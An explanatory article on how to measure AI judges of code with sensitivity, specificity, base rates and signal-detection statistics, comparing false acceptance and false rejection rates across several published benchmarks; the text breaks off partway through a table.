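# Sensitivity and specificity of AI judges of code

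## What do sensitivity, specificity and base rate mean for an AI judge of code?

An AI judge of code is a language model that decides whether a piece of code, or a summary of code, is correct or good enough. Often another AI model, the code generator, wrote the code. The judge can err by accepting faulty code or by rejecting correct code, and these errors are measured separately. Sensitivity is the share of faulty code that the judge rejects, and specificity is the share of correct code that it accepts. Interpreting a single verdict also requires the base rate, which is the share of all the judged code that is faulty. Doctors use the same three numbers for medical tests, with a disease in place of the fault.

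### What the judge does, and why anyone uses one

The standard way to check whether code works is to run it against tests, small programs that feed it chosen inputs and check the outputs. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 42 studies of AI judges in software engineering, points out that writing a thorough test suite and building the environment to run it in both take a lot of human effort. Tests can also be weak, so a function may pass them all and still fail on an input nobody tried. A plain-language summary of code can't be run at all, which leaves human reviewers. In a survey cited in the review, 84% of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because of the time, specialised knowledge and money it takes. The review found one study of AI judges from 2023, 15 from 2024 and 26 from 2025 up to August. Twenty-seven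 of the 42 dealt with generated code.

AI judges of code have several uses. In code review, the judge reads a proposed change to a program and accepts or rejects it. When a code generator makes many attempts at one task, the judge picks which one to keep. In training, the judge's verdict can serve as the reward, so a judge that accepts faulty code trains the generator to write more of it. Researchers may also use a judge to mark models' answers and publish the share it accepts as the score, which will be too high if the judge is lenient and too low if it is harsh.

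He and colleagues define the judge as a function that takes the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item or items, and optionally a reference solution. It returns a result and, optionally, an explanation and feedback. Sensitivity and specificity suit the type of evaluation in which the judge looks at one item and answers yes or no. They also suit a judge that scores code from 1 to 10, once someone sets a minimum passing score. They do not directly suit a judge that only picks the better of two programs, because it will pick one even when both are faulty.

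### One thousand changes

Suppose a code generator submits 1,000 changes and the judge reads each of them. A careful investigation later establishes that 200 were faulty and 800 correct. (How far anyone can trust such an investigation is a separate problem.) The numbers are invented:

| | Judge flags | Judge accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faulty** | 160 (true positives, TP) | 40 (false negatives, FN) | 200 |
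| **Correct** | 80 (false positives, FP) | 720 (true negatives, TN) | 800 |
| **Total** | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

A positive is a change that the judge flagged, and a true positive is one it was right to flag. The 40 false negatives are faults it missed, and the 80 false positives are false alarms.

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) gives examples of both errors. The most common reason for a wrong acceptance, at 37%, was that the judge overlooked a bug, such as a missing check for null (empty) values that the task description explicitly required. Misreading a statement in the code caused 19% of the wrong rejections. In others, the judge rejected code over elements it could not see, although they belonged to the standard Java library.

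All the basic rates come from the four inner cells of the table:

| Rate | Meaning | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of faulty changes the judge flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 160/200 = 80% |
| False acceptance rate | Share of faulty changes the judge accepts | FN / (TP + FN) | 40/200 = 20% |
| Specificity | Share of correct changes the judge accepts | TN / (TN + FP) | 720/800 = 90% |
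| False rejection rate | Share of correct changes the judge flags | FP / (TN + FP) | 80/800 = 10% |
| Base rate | Share of all changes that are faulty | (TP + FN) / all | 200/1,000 = 20% |
| Precision | Share of flagged changes that are faulty | TP / (TP + FP) | 160/240 = 67% |
| Escape share | Share of accepted changes that are faulty | FN / (FN + TN) | 40/760 = 5.3% |
| Youden's index (J) | Sensitivity + specificity − 1 | TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP) − 1 | 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7 |

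The 40 missed faults are 20% of the faulty changes, 5.3% of the accepted changes and 4% of all changes. Any of these percentages could be called "the rate at which the judge lets bugs through", so a vendor and a customer could quote different ones in good faith. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) distinguishes joint from conditional probabilities. The 4% is the joint probability that a change is faulty and the judge accepts it. The 20% is the conditional probability that the judge accepts a change, given that the change is faulty. Readers need to know the denominator to interpret any error rate a paper quotes.

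Youden's index, J, is the share of faulty changes a judge flags minus the share of correct changes it flags. The judge here flags 80% of faulty changes and 10% of correct ones, so its J is 0.7. A judge that flagged 30% of all changes at random would have a J of 0, because it would flag faulty and correct changes at the same rate. A perfect judge would have a J of 1. Two judges with the same J can still differ in which errors they tend to make. A second judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% also has a J of 0.7, but on these 1,000 changes it would miss fewer faults (20) and raise more false alarms (160).

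Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is 88% in the example. That is only 8 percentage points higher than the 80% a judge would reach by accepting every change without reading it.

### Which rates depend on the base rate

Sensitivity, specificity and their complementary error rates are conditional on the truth, so each uses only one row of the table, either the faulty changes or the correct ones. J combines one rate from each row without pooling their counts. Precision and the escape share are conditional on the verdict, so each uses one column, which includes both faulty and correct changes.

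Now let the generator improve, so that only 50 changes in 1,000 are faulty, while the faults it still makes are as hard to spot as before and its correct code is as easy to recognise. The judge flags 40 of the 50 faulty changes and 95 of the 950 correct ones. Its sensitivity is still 80% and its specificity 90%, but most of its flags are now false alarms. The table sets this case beside the original one and beside a generator that is wrong half the time:

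| Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Precision | Escape share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 90% | 0.7 | 30% | 1.2% | 89.5% |
| 20% | 80% | 90% | 0.7 | 67% | 5.3% | 88% |
| 50% | 80% | 90% | 0.7 | 89% | 18% | 85% |

The reason is arithmetical. Multiply the number of correct changes by some factor *k*, and both cells in that row grow by *k*, so any ratio within the row stays where it was. Precision becomes TP / (TP + *k*·FP), which has to move unless there are no false alarms at all. The escape share becomes FN / (FN + *k*·TN), which has to move unless the judge misses nothing (or accepts no correct code, in which case every accepted change is faulty anyway). With *s* for sensitivity, *c* for specificity and *b* for the base rate, the general formulas are:

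- precision = *s·b* / [*s·b* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)]
- escape share = (1 − *s*)*b* / [(1 − *s*)*b* + *c*(1 − *b*)]

All of this assumes that only the base rate changes. A change in the proportion of faulty code doesn't by itself change sensitivity or specificity, but a new generator may also make subtler mistakes, which can lower sensitivity.

Experimenters often choose the base rate, and that choice affects the precision they measure. If a benchmark contains equal numbers of faulty and correct programs, the precision measured on it applies to settings where half of all code is faulty. The preliminary experiment in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) is an extreme case. Models were given task descriptions with correct reference implementations and asked whether each implementation met its description. Because the set contains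 no faulty code, every flag is a false alarm and precision is zero by construction. The design can measure specificity but not sensitivity, so a judge that approved everything would get a perfect score.

Sensitivity, specificity and the base rate together determine every cell of the table as a proportion of all items. Sensitivity and specificity are enough to describe the judge's behaviour because, as Ashby and Wenger (2023) explain in *Statistical Decision Theory*, the experimenter fixes the total of each row, so knowing one cell in a row gives the other. The base rate gives the relative size of the two rows.

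### Where the framework came from

One of the two traditions behind these terms is signal detection theory, which grew out of radar and sonar, although the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science dates its core ideas back more than a century. Ashby and Wenger trace its basic vocabulary of hits, misses and false alarms to the Second World War, when an operator might have to decide whether to drop a depth charge on what could be an enemy submarine. *The theory of signal detectability* (Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, 1954) describes the general problem, in which an observer receives a varying voltage and must decide whether its source is noise alone or a signal plus noise. In the same journal issue, *The human use of information* (Tanner and Swets, 1954) applied the theory to human eyesight and found that observers tended towards the behaviour that would maximise their expected gain. Psychologists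 had long counted how often people detected a faint sound or light. According to Acoustics Today (2021), they had treated false alarms mainly as a correction to that count, whereas the new theory combined hits and false alarms into one measure of how well the observer could detect the signal. Green and Swets's *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966) is a book-length account of the theory and its uses. The theory provided a way to separate an observer's ability from the observer's readiness to say yes, which a table of errors alone cannot do.

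The other tradition is medical screening. Yerushalmy (1947), in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, compared four ways of taking chest X-rays to find tuberculosis. About 1,200 people at a Veterans' Administration institution had all four, and five specialists read the films independently. Yerushalmy defined sensitivity as the probability of correctly diagnosing a positive case and specificity as the probability of correctly diagnosing a negative one, the definitions still used today. They were hard to apply because nobody knew independently who was ill, and one specialist picked out nearly twice as many positives as another from the same films.

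Berkson argued in *Cost-Utility as a Measure of the Efficiency of a Test* (1947) that a test needs two numbers rather than a single index. Youden nevertheless proposed a single index three years later, in *Index for rating diagnostic tests* (1950), because medical researchers wanted an objective way to decide whether two imperfect tests differed in their power to tell the ill from the healthy. By 2000, Swets and colleagues were treating diagnosis as a general problem shared by many fields. Their examples include cancer, violent behaviour, cracks in aircraft wings and flawed items on an assembly line. The assembly-line example is about as close to code review as the older literature comes.

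### Which outcome counts as positive

The word "specificity" had conflicting meanings at first. Berkson tied it to the number of false positives a test produces, so higher specificity was worse, while for Yerushalmy higher specificity was better. Yerushalmy's meaning became the standard one. In the work on AI judges, there is a different confusion about the word "positive".

Yerushalmy calls a person positive if they have the characteristic that the examination is meant to detect. By that rule, faulty code is the positive class in code review, and the definitions above follow this convention. Many papers on AI judges instead ask the judge whether the code is correct and count "yes" as the positive answer. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), for example, defines the false positive rate as the rate at which models accept buggy implementations, and the false negative rate as the rate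 at which they reject correct ones. The two 2025 papers on code described earlier use the terms the same way. Both conventions are valid, but they swap the two error rates, so a reader who carries a figure from one to the other without converting it may mistake a lenient judge for a strict one, or the reverse.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, offer a clean case to practise on. They write about judges of model answers in general, take correct answers as the positive class, and illustrate their method with a judge whose sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity 0.7. The conversion runs as follows:

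| Term when correct code is positive | Value for the judge in Lee and colleagues | Term when a fault is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (also recall, true positive rate) | 0.9 | Specificity |
| Specificity (also true negative rate) | 0.7 | Sensitivity |
| False positive rate | 0.3 | False acceptance rate |
| False negative rate | 0.1 | False rejection rate |
| Precision | Depends on the base rate | 1 − escape share |

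On the 1,000 changes, that judge catches 140 of the 200 faults and misses 60. Somebody who read the "sensitivity of 0.9" as the share of faults caught would expect it to miss 20. Precision also depends on which class is positive. The judge accepts 720 correct changes and 60 faulty ones, so its precision is 92% if correct code is the positive class. It flags 140 faulty changes and 80 correct ones, so its precision is 64% if faulty code is the positive class.

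J is 0.6 and accuracy is the same under both conventions, so neither can be used to detect a mix-up. The safest check is to find the term a paper uses when the judge accepts a bug. If the term is "false positive", the paper's sensitivity and specificity need to be swapped.

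## How often do AI judges accept faulty code and reject correct code?

In published experiments, AI judges of code have missed from none to more than two thirds of the faults, and have rejected from 1% to more than half of the correct code. Some judges accept most faulty code and reject little correct code, while others do the reverse. The same model can show either pattern, depending on the code it judges.

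### Older models on Java and Python functions

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, published in July 2025, tested eight models as judges. The models first wrote solutions to problems from CoderEval, a benchmark whose problems each come with a description, tests and a human-written solution. Each model then judged 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions, including its own solutions and the human-written ones. It saw the description, the function's signature (its name and inputs) and the code, but no tests or reference solution. Code counted as correct if it passed the tests. The researchers had already dropped 86 of the 460 problems because their tests were plainly unreliable, in some cases passing even an empty function.

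GPT-4-turbo was the best judge overall. It accepted 50% of the faulty Java methods and rejected 28% of the correct ones, which gives a J of 0.22. On Python it accepted 35% of the faulty functions and rejected 54% of the correct ones, for a J of 0.11, so it was stricter than on Java but worse at telling faulty code from correct code. Some of the smaller models could hardly tell the two apart. DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, for example, accepted 79% of the faulty Java methods and 82% of the correct ones.

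To find out why the judges erred, the researchers read 15 wrong acceptances and 15 wrong rejections from each model. Overlooked bugs were the most common cause of wrong acceptances. The second most common (32%) was missing context, where the judge did not know that a correct solution needed an object or function from elsewhere in the project. Ambiguous task descriptions contributed to 27% of wrong acceptances, and the researchers do not regard these as true failures of the judge. The largest group of wrong rejections (33%) were hallucinations, in which the judge criticised statements that did not appear in the function or complained that the code ignored a requirement it met. In other wrong rejections, the judge made complaints unrelated to correctness, such as that the code was slow.

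Most of these models' errors came from misreading the code they were given, although these labels make missing context look like a major cause. When the researchers repeated the analysis on only the 80 Java and 58 Python functions that needed nothing from outside the standard library, the results barely changed.

The researchers also tested how well the judges understood code they had accepted. They took 332 correct functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted and made two new versions of each, one with a small bug inserted automatically by a program and one with a harmless rewrite, such as a "for" loop turned into an equivalent "while" loop. GPT-4-turbo flagged at least 88% of the buggy Java versions and 97% of the buggy Python ones. It also flagged 21% of the harmless Java rewrites and 36% of the Python ones. Its J was therefore at least 0.67 on Java and 0.61 on Python,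 several times its J on faults that models had made themselves. The comparison somewhat overstates the judge's ability, because GPT-4-turbo had already judged all 332 originals correctly.

All eight models date from 2023 or 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to current judges. Later experiments found much better discrimination on short, self-contained code, but recent models still had J values of only about 0.2 to 0.4 on patches to large projects.

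### Hardware modules

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 reviewers on Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. One model, Claude Haiku 5.5, counts as two reviewers because it ran both with and without extended thinking. The benchmark has 114 pairs of modules. The modules in a pair have the same specification and both compile, but only one passes its simulation tests. Of the faulty modules, 97 are real failures by AI code generators, and engineers planted the faults in the other 17. The reviewer sees the specification and one module of the pair, and answers "correct" or "buggy", or abstains.

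RTLReviewBench pairs faulty and correct modules that implement the same designs, which makes the two error rates easier to compare. In an unpaired set like CoderEval, most faulty solutions tend to come from the harder problems, so a judge may miss faults partly because the tasks are difficult.

Eleven of the 12 reviewers missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but their false rejection rates ranged from 2% to 59%. The other, Llama 3.3 70B, missed 26% of the faulty modules and rejected 41% of the correct ones. Together, the 12 reviewers made 325 false rejections and missed 59 bugs, and Llama accounted for 30 of those misses. Claude Haiku 5.5 without extended thinking missed four bugs and made two false rejections in 228 verdicts, for a J of 0.95. GPT-4.1 missed two bugs but rejected 67 correct modules.

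Each reviewer judged 114 faulty modules, so the low miss rates are not very precise. A reviewer that missed four (3.5%) could have a true miss rate anywhere from 1.0% to 8.7%. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed none, but its true rate could still be as high as 3.2%. The differences in false rejection rates are far larger than this uncertainty.

Mahmud read the false rejections and found three recurring causes: reviewers misapplied the rules of Verilog, added requirements that were not in the specification, or objected to legal constructs from newer versions of the language. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected a correct multiplier on the grounds that one operation would cut a result down to 4 bits, when the language standard keeps all 8. Only one module labeled correct was rejected by all 12 reviewers, and its code contradicted the specification, so those rejections had some basis.

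### Correct flags with false explanations

A reviewer that flags a faulty module gets credit even if its stated reason is wrong, so Mahmud audited the explanations for all 1,309 correct flags. Mahmud gave two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each explanation without the reviewer's identity, along with both modules and the output of the failed simulation. The models judged whether the explanation identified the real defect at least in part, described a defect that did not exist, or was too vague to tell. A third model settled disagreements. A human checked the 50 explanations that the models had labelled false and agreed with 48 of those labels.

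Overall, 94% of the correct flags came with the right reason. The share was much lower for the weakest reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B, which flagged 74% of the faulty modules but identified the real defect in only 41%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both flagged a module whose reset signal worked at the wrong time, but they cited a different, legal statement and didn't mention the reset. A developer who followed their advice would have rewritten the legal statement and left the fault in place.

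The audit also helps show whether reviewers that reject a lot of code are finding real defects. GPT-4.1 flagged 98% of the faulty modules and identified the real defect in 90% of all faulty modules, so most of its detections were not luck. Its weakness was that it also flagged 59% of the correct modules.

The auditors were themselves AI judges, and both rated explanations from their own model family more favourably, by up to 9 percentage points in the case of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Using auditors from two companies and a tie-breaker from a third reduces this bias but may not remove it.

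### Calls to things that do not exist

*DELULU* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern with some of the same models. Its benchmark covers code completion, where a model fills a gap in an existing file. It contains 1,951 pairs of completions in seven programming languages. In each pair, one completion is correct and the other differs only in one element, a method, parameter, variable or imported package that does not exist. The researchers ran every file to confirm that the correct version worked and the faulty one produced the expected error. Three experts then reviewed the pairs.

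All eight judges missed faults more often than they rejected correct code. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, missed 6.2% of the faulty completions and rejected 1.8% of the correct ones. The weakest, GPT-4o-mini, missed 28.4% and rejected 20.9%, while GPT-5.4 missed 13.5% and rejected 3.8%. Because old and new models judged the same items, these differences are fairly direct evidence that judges have improved.

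Three models appear in both benchmarks, and in each case the more common error changes:

| Judge | Hardware: false acceptance | Hardware: false rejection | Completions: false acceptance | Completions: false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 11.4% | 13.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 13.5% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.6% | 53.5% | 19.7% | 13.1% |

Part of the reason is how Erfanian and colleagues chose their pairs of faulty and correct code. They kept a pair only if at least one model on a panel of four accepted the faulty version or at least two rejected the correct version. This favoured faults that are easy to miss, so the measured miss rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary faults of the same kind. GPT-5.2-Codex was on the panel and was also one of the eight judges tested, so its miss rate of 8.8% is especially likely to be inflated.

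### Patches to real projects

Judges missed far more faults in Li's (2026) experiment, *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an AI agent has to fix a problem reported in a real software project on GitHub. The agent submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the project's code, and the patch counts as correct if the project's tests then pass. Li collected the patches that 35 publicly released agents had submitted for 250 of these problems. Three models each judged 8,743 patches. They saw the project's name, the problem report and the patch, but not the rest of the code or any test results.

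At the median across the 35 agents, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini both accepted about 66% of the faulty patches, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%. They rejected 10%, 13% and 22% of the correct patches, respectively. The false acceptance rate ranged from 2% to 95% across individual agents, so a team cannot predict the rates for its own code generator from these medians.

GPT-6 Sol accepted fewer faulty patches and rejected more correct ones than the other two judges, as a stricter judge would. Strictness doesn't fully explain the difference, because GPT-6 Sol was also better at telling faulty patches from correct ones, with a J of about 0.38, compared with 0.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.21 for GPT-5 mini. All three did this poorly compared with the better hardware reviewers.

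Faulty tests could account for some of these apparent errors, since a patch can fail a test and still be a reasonable fix. Li had another model review a sample of the doubtful patches and adjusted the rates accordingly. The average false acceptance rates fell by only two to four percentage points.

### A judge that reads crash logs

None of these judges could see what happened when the code ran. The judge in *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) could, but it had a different task. AI agents look for known security flaws in two browser engines and the Linux kernel, and write an input that triggers the flaw. Because an input may crash the program through an unrelated bug, *SEC-bench Pro* runs each one on three versions of the program: the vulnerable one, the one with the developers' fix, and the latest one. The judge reads the logs from all three and a description of the flaw, then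 decides whether the agent has triggered the right one.

Agents succeeded in 464 runs, where a run is one agent's attempt at one flaw. The judge rejected 13 of these, a false rejection rate of 2.8%. It also accepted four unsuccessful runs. Most unsuccessful runs never crashed the program, so they were trivial to reject. A fairer measure of false acceptance uses only the 117 runs in which the program crashed for the wrong reason, and the judge accepted 3.4% of those.

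The judge's low error rates depended on more than access to logs. A simple rule that accepts any crash would have accepted all 117 misleading runs. Other benchmarks use a stricter rule that requires the crash to disappear once the developers' fix is in place. That rule wrongly accepted 29 runs and rejected 204 successful ones, often because the fixed version still ended with some error. The judge did better because it could also consider the crash's location and type. It made all 17 of its mistakes on the Linux kernel and none on the browser engines, whose crash reports give the exact file and line.

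This experiment is a useful contrast to the others, but it doesn't test whether logs help a judge of code. The judge matched a crash to a description, which is a narrower task than deciding whether a program meets its specification, and the researchers didn't try the same judge without the logs. They also determined the correct answers by checking the judge's verdicts by hand, which may have made them somewhat more likely to agree with it.

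### The rates side by side

The table gives the error rates of selected judges, with a fault as the positive class. For SEC-bench Pro, a "fault" is a run that crashed the program without triggering the right flaw. J is approximate for the SWE-bench Verified judges because it is calculated from their median rates.

| Benchmark | Judge | False acceptance | False rejection | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
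| CoderEval, Java | GPT-4-turbo | 50% | 28% | 0.22 |
| CoderEval, Python | GPT-4-turbo | 35% | 54% | 0.11 |
| RTLReviewBench | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 0.95 |
| RTLReviewBench | GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 0.68 |
| RTLReviewBench | GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 0.39 |
| RTLReviewBench | Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 0.32 |
| DELULU | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.2% | 1.8% | 0.92 |
| DELULU | GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 3.8% | 0.83 |
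| DELULU | GPT-4o-mini | 28.4% | 20.9% | 0.51 |
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% | 0.38 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% | 0.25 |
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% | 0.21 |
| SEC-bench Pro (with crash logs) | Unnamed model | 3.4% | 2.8% | 0.94 |

GPT-4.1 on hardware and GPT-6 Sol on patches have almost the same J, yet one misses 2% of faults and the other 40%.

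### Why the results differ

The results for the three models that judged both hardware and completions show that a model's tendency to accept or reject too much depends on the task, the prompt or both. Comparing the benchmarks cannot show which difference matters, because they differ in many ways at once. The experiments avoided this problem by changing only the source of the bugs or only the prompt.

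For 42 of the hardware designs, Mahmud had both a real bug from a code generator and an artificial one, made by changing a single operator or value in the correct module. The 12 reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 artificial ones (1.8%). GPT-4-turbo's success with inserted bugs in the CoderEval experiment is consistent with this difference. Artificial bugs are probably easier to catch because they leave one visibly odd detail in otherwise correct code, while a code generator writes the surrounding code to fit its mistake. A benchmark made of artificial bugs can therefore overstate how reliably judges catch real ones.

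However, the effect is only about four percentage points, which is much too small to explain the main disagreement. The gap between hardware modules and GitHub patches is more than 30 points even for GPT-6 Sol. Artificial faults are also not always easy to catch. Judges missed between 6% and 28% of the faults in DELULU, which are also artificial.

The hardware prompt told judges not to assume that code is correct because its syntax is valid, and to give the verdict before the reason. The judges in DELULU reasoned first. When Mahmud asked for step-by-step reasoning first, GPT-5.4's false rejection rate fell from 29% to 19%, while its false acceptance rate stayed at 3.5%. The prompt therefore explains some of the excess rejections, but most of GPT-5.4's errors were still false rejections on hardware and false acceptances on completions.

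The remaining explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is indirect.

**Missing context** may explain the high false acceptance rates that Li found. A GitHub patch changes a few lines in a project that the judge cannot see, so it may look sensible and still break something elsewhere, whereas a hardware module in RTLReviewBench is complete in itself. DELULU offers some support for this explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 judged both versions correctly in 98% of the pairs with an undefined variable, where the file itself usually contains the answer, but in only 83% of those with imported packages, where the judge has to know what exists outside the file.

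Some evidence also counts against the missing-context explanation. GPT-4-turbo did no better on CoderEval functions that needed nothing from outside, though this may only mean that an older model struggled even with all the context it needed. Extra text also does not necessarily supply the missing context. When Li showed judges the agent's closing message along with the patch in a randomised test, their false acceptance rates changed by less than 1.5 percentage points on average. Showing them the surrounding code might work better, but the experiment did not test this.

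**Completeness of the specification.** Differences in how complete the specifications are would fit the pattern of errors across all three benchmarks, but none of the experiments gave the same judge a more detailed and a less detailed specification for the same code. Mahmud excluded hardware tasks with incomplete specifications, and the remaining specifications have a median of 132 words for a module of about 22 lines. This detail should help a judge find faults, but it also gives the judge many opportunities to claim that the code breaks a rule. DELULU has no specification, and a completion is correct if it runs without the expected error, so a judge has fewer grounds for a mistaken objection. A GitHub report is in between. It describes a problem but may leave out behaviour that the tests check, so a patch can satisfy the whole report and still fail.

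**Length of the code.** Among the hardware modules, the longer designs with several interacting parts had the most false rejections. Most of these designs also came from a newer source than the rest, so the models were less likely to have seen them in training, which could by itself have made them harder to judge. Length alone is not enough to cause false rejections. The files in DELULU average 153 lines, several times the length of a typical hardware module, yet the better judges rejected very few correct completions.

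The low error rates in SEC-bench Pro suggest that a judge of ordinary code would also benefit from seeing the code run. But the best hardware reviewers had similarly low error rates without running anything, so execution is not always necessary. It may matter most for patches to large projects, where reading the patch alone has worked very badly.

Most of the faulty hardware modules came from Qwen2.5-Coder, an older family of models, while many of the patches came from much stronger agents that could run commands as they worked. Such agents can find and correct their obvious mistakes before submitting, which would leave mainly subtle ones for the judge. False acceptance rates ranged from 2% to 95% across the agents that wrote the patches. Researchers could test how much of this difference is due to subtler faults and how much to missing context by giving the same judge the same patches with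 and without the surrounding code and the results of running it.

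## Does a stricter judge see faults better, or only reject more?

In the experiments that can test this, a stricter judge mostly just rejects more. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen asked AI judges to explain their verdicts and propose fixes. The judges missed fewer bugs but rejected much more correct code, and they were not clearly better at telling correct code from buggy code. Having the judge write its reasoning before its verdict worked better, at least for some models. Distinguishing a gain in ability from a change in strictness requires a model of how the judge decides, which signal detection theory provides.

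### Two distributions and a threshold

Suppose that reading a piece of code gives the judge evidence that the code is faulty, expressed as a single number. Faulty code tends to produce more evidence than correct code, but the two overlap because some correct functions look odd and some bugs are well hidden. In the simplest version of the model, the evidence from correct code follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The evidence from faulty code follows the same distribution, but with a higher mean. The distance between the two means, d′ (read "d-prime"), measures discrimination. The judge flags the code whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, *k*.

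Sensitivity is then the share of the faulty-code distribution that lies above *k*, and the false rejection rate is the share of the correct-code distribution above *k*. Write z(*p*) for the point on a standard normal distribution that has a share *p* below it, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The model implies that z(sensitivity) = d′ − *k* and z(false rejection rate) = −*k*. Subtracting the second from the first removes the threshold and leaves discrimination:

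- d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false rejection rate)

Averaging the two and reversing the sign gives the position of the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the two means:

- c = −½[z(sensitivity) + z(false rejection rate)] = *k* − d′/2

When c is 0, the judge's two error rates are equal. A positive c means a lenient judge, which needs more evidence before it flags, and a negative c means a strict one. (If correct code is the positive class, d′ stays the same and c changes sign.)

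The judge in the example of 1,000 changes had a sensitivity of 80% and a false rejection rate of 10%. Its d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, and its c is 0.22. The second judge in that example, with rates of 90% and 20%, has the same d′ and a c of −0.22. The second judge is stricter, but according to the model the two are equally good at telling faulty code from correct code.

If the threshold of such a judge slides from very high to very low, both rates rise together from 0% to 100%. The pairs of rates it passes through form the ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic", a name left over from radar). Here are four points on the curve for a d′ of 2.12:

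| False rejection rate | Sensitivity | J |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 80% | 0.70 |
| 20% | 90% | 0.70 |
| 50% | 98% | 0.48 |

Youden's index, J, changes along the curve even though discrimination does not. It is highest where the two error rates are equal and lower for very strict or very lenient judges. In the earlier comparisons, GPT-4.1 on hardware and GPT-6 Sol on GitHub patches had almost the same J, but their d′ values are about 1.8 and 1.0. On the patches, GPT-6 Sol had a much higher J than Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.38 against 0.25), but their d′ values are about 1.0 and 0.9. Most of the gap in J comes from Gemini 3.5 Flash's leniency.

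The same calculation applies to GPT-4-turbo's results on CoderEval, reported in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*. On Java, its sensitivity was 50% and its false rejection rate 28%, so d′ = 0 + 0.58 = 0.58 and c = 0.29, a lenient threshold. On Python, the rates were 65% and 54%, so d′ = 0.39 − 0.10 = 0.29 and c = −0.24, a strict threshold.

A d′ of 0.29 is easier to interpret when converted to the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty item gives the judge more evidence of a fault than a randomly chosen correct one. Under the equal-spread model, d′ = √2 · z(AUC). GPT-4-turbo would therefore rate a faulty function as more suspect than a correct one 66% of the time in Java and 58% of the time in Python, compared with 50% for guessing.

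### Asking for an explanation and a fix

Jin and Chen paired a correct program with a buggy one for each of more than 700 short Python tasks from three benchmarks (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs). Five models judged every program under three prompts. The first asked only for a yes-or-no verdict on whether the code met the requirement. The second asked for the verdict and then a short explanation. The third asked for the verdict and, if it was no, an explanation and corrected code.

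On the 164 HumanEval tasks, the third prompt cut the number of buggy programs that GPT-4o accepted from 4 to 0, but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 43 to 120. J fell from 0.71 to 0.27, as if GPT-4o had lost most of its ability to tell buggy programs from correct ones.

To calculate d′ for the longer prompt, one first has to deal with the zero. A sensitivity of exactly 100% has an infinite z, which says more about the size of the sample than about the judge. A common remedy, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, for both prompts:

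- Verdict only: sensitivity is 160.5/165 = 97.3% and the false rejection rate is 43.5/165 = 26.4%, so d′ = 1.92 + 0.63 = 2.55 and c = −0.65.
- Verdict, explanation and fix: sensitivity is 164.5/165 = 99.7% and the false rejection rate is 120.5/165 = 73.0%, so d′ = 2.74 − 0.61 = 2.13 and c = −1.68.

GPT-4o became much stricter, and its discrimination, if anything, fell. The fall is not solid evidence, because the corrected d′ depends on the half a bug that the correction added. A sturdier check is to assume that d′ stayed at 2.55 and only the threshold moved, until GPT-4o rejected 73% of the correct programs. We would then expect about 0.1 accepted bugs in 164, so the change of threshold alone is enough to explain why there were none. The second prompt, which asked for an explanation but no fix, gives a d′ of 2.53, nearly the same as the plain prompt's, and a c of −1.48.

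The other four models became stricter under the longest prompt too. The table compares the verdict-only prompt with that prompt on HumanEval, using the same correction:

| Judge | Bugs accepted | Correct programs rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4 → 0 | 43 → 120 | 2.55 → 2.13 | −0.65 → −1.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 → 1 | 43 → 59 | 2.55 → 2.72 | −0.65 → −1.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14 → 9 | 42 → 56 | 2.00 → 1.98 | −0.35 → −0.58 |
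| Mistral Small 3.1 | 11 → 8 | 59 → 80 | 1.83 → 1.66 | −0.56 → −0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28 → 10 | 94 → 138 | 0.76 → 0.53 | −0.56 → −1.26 |

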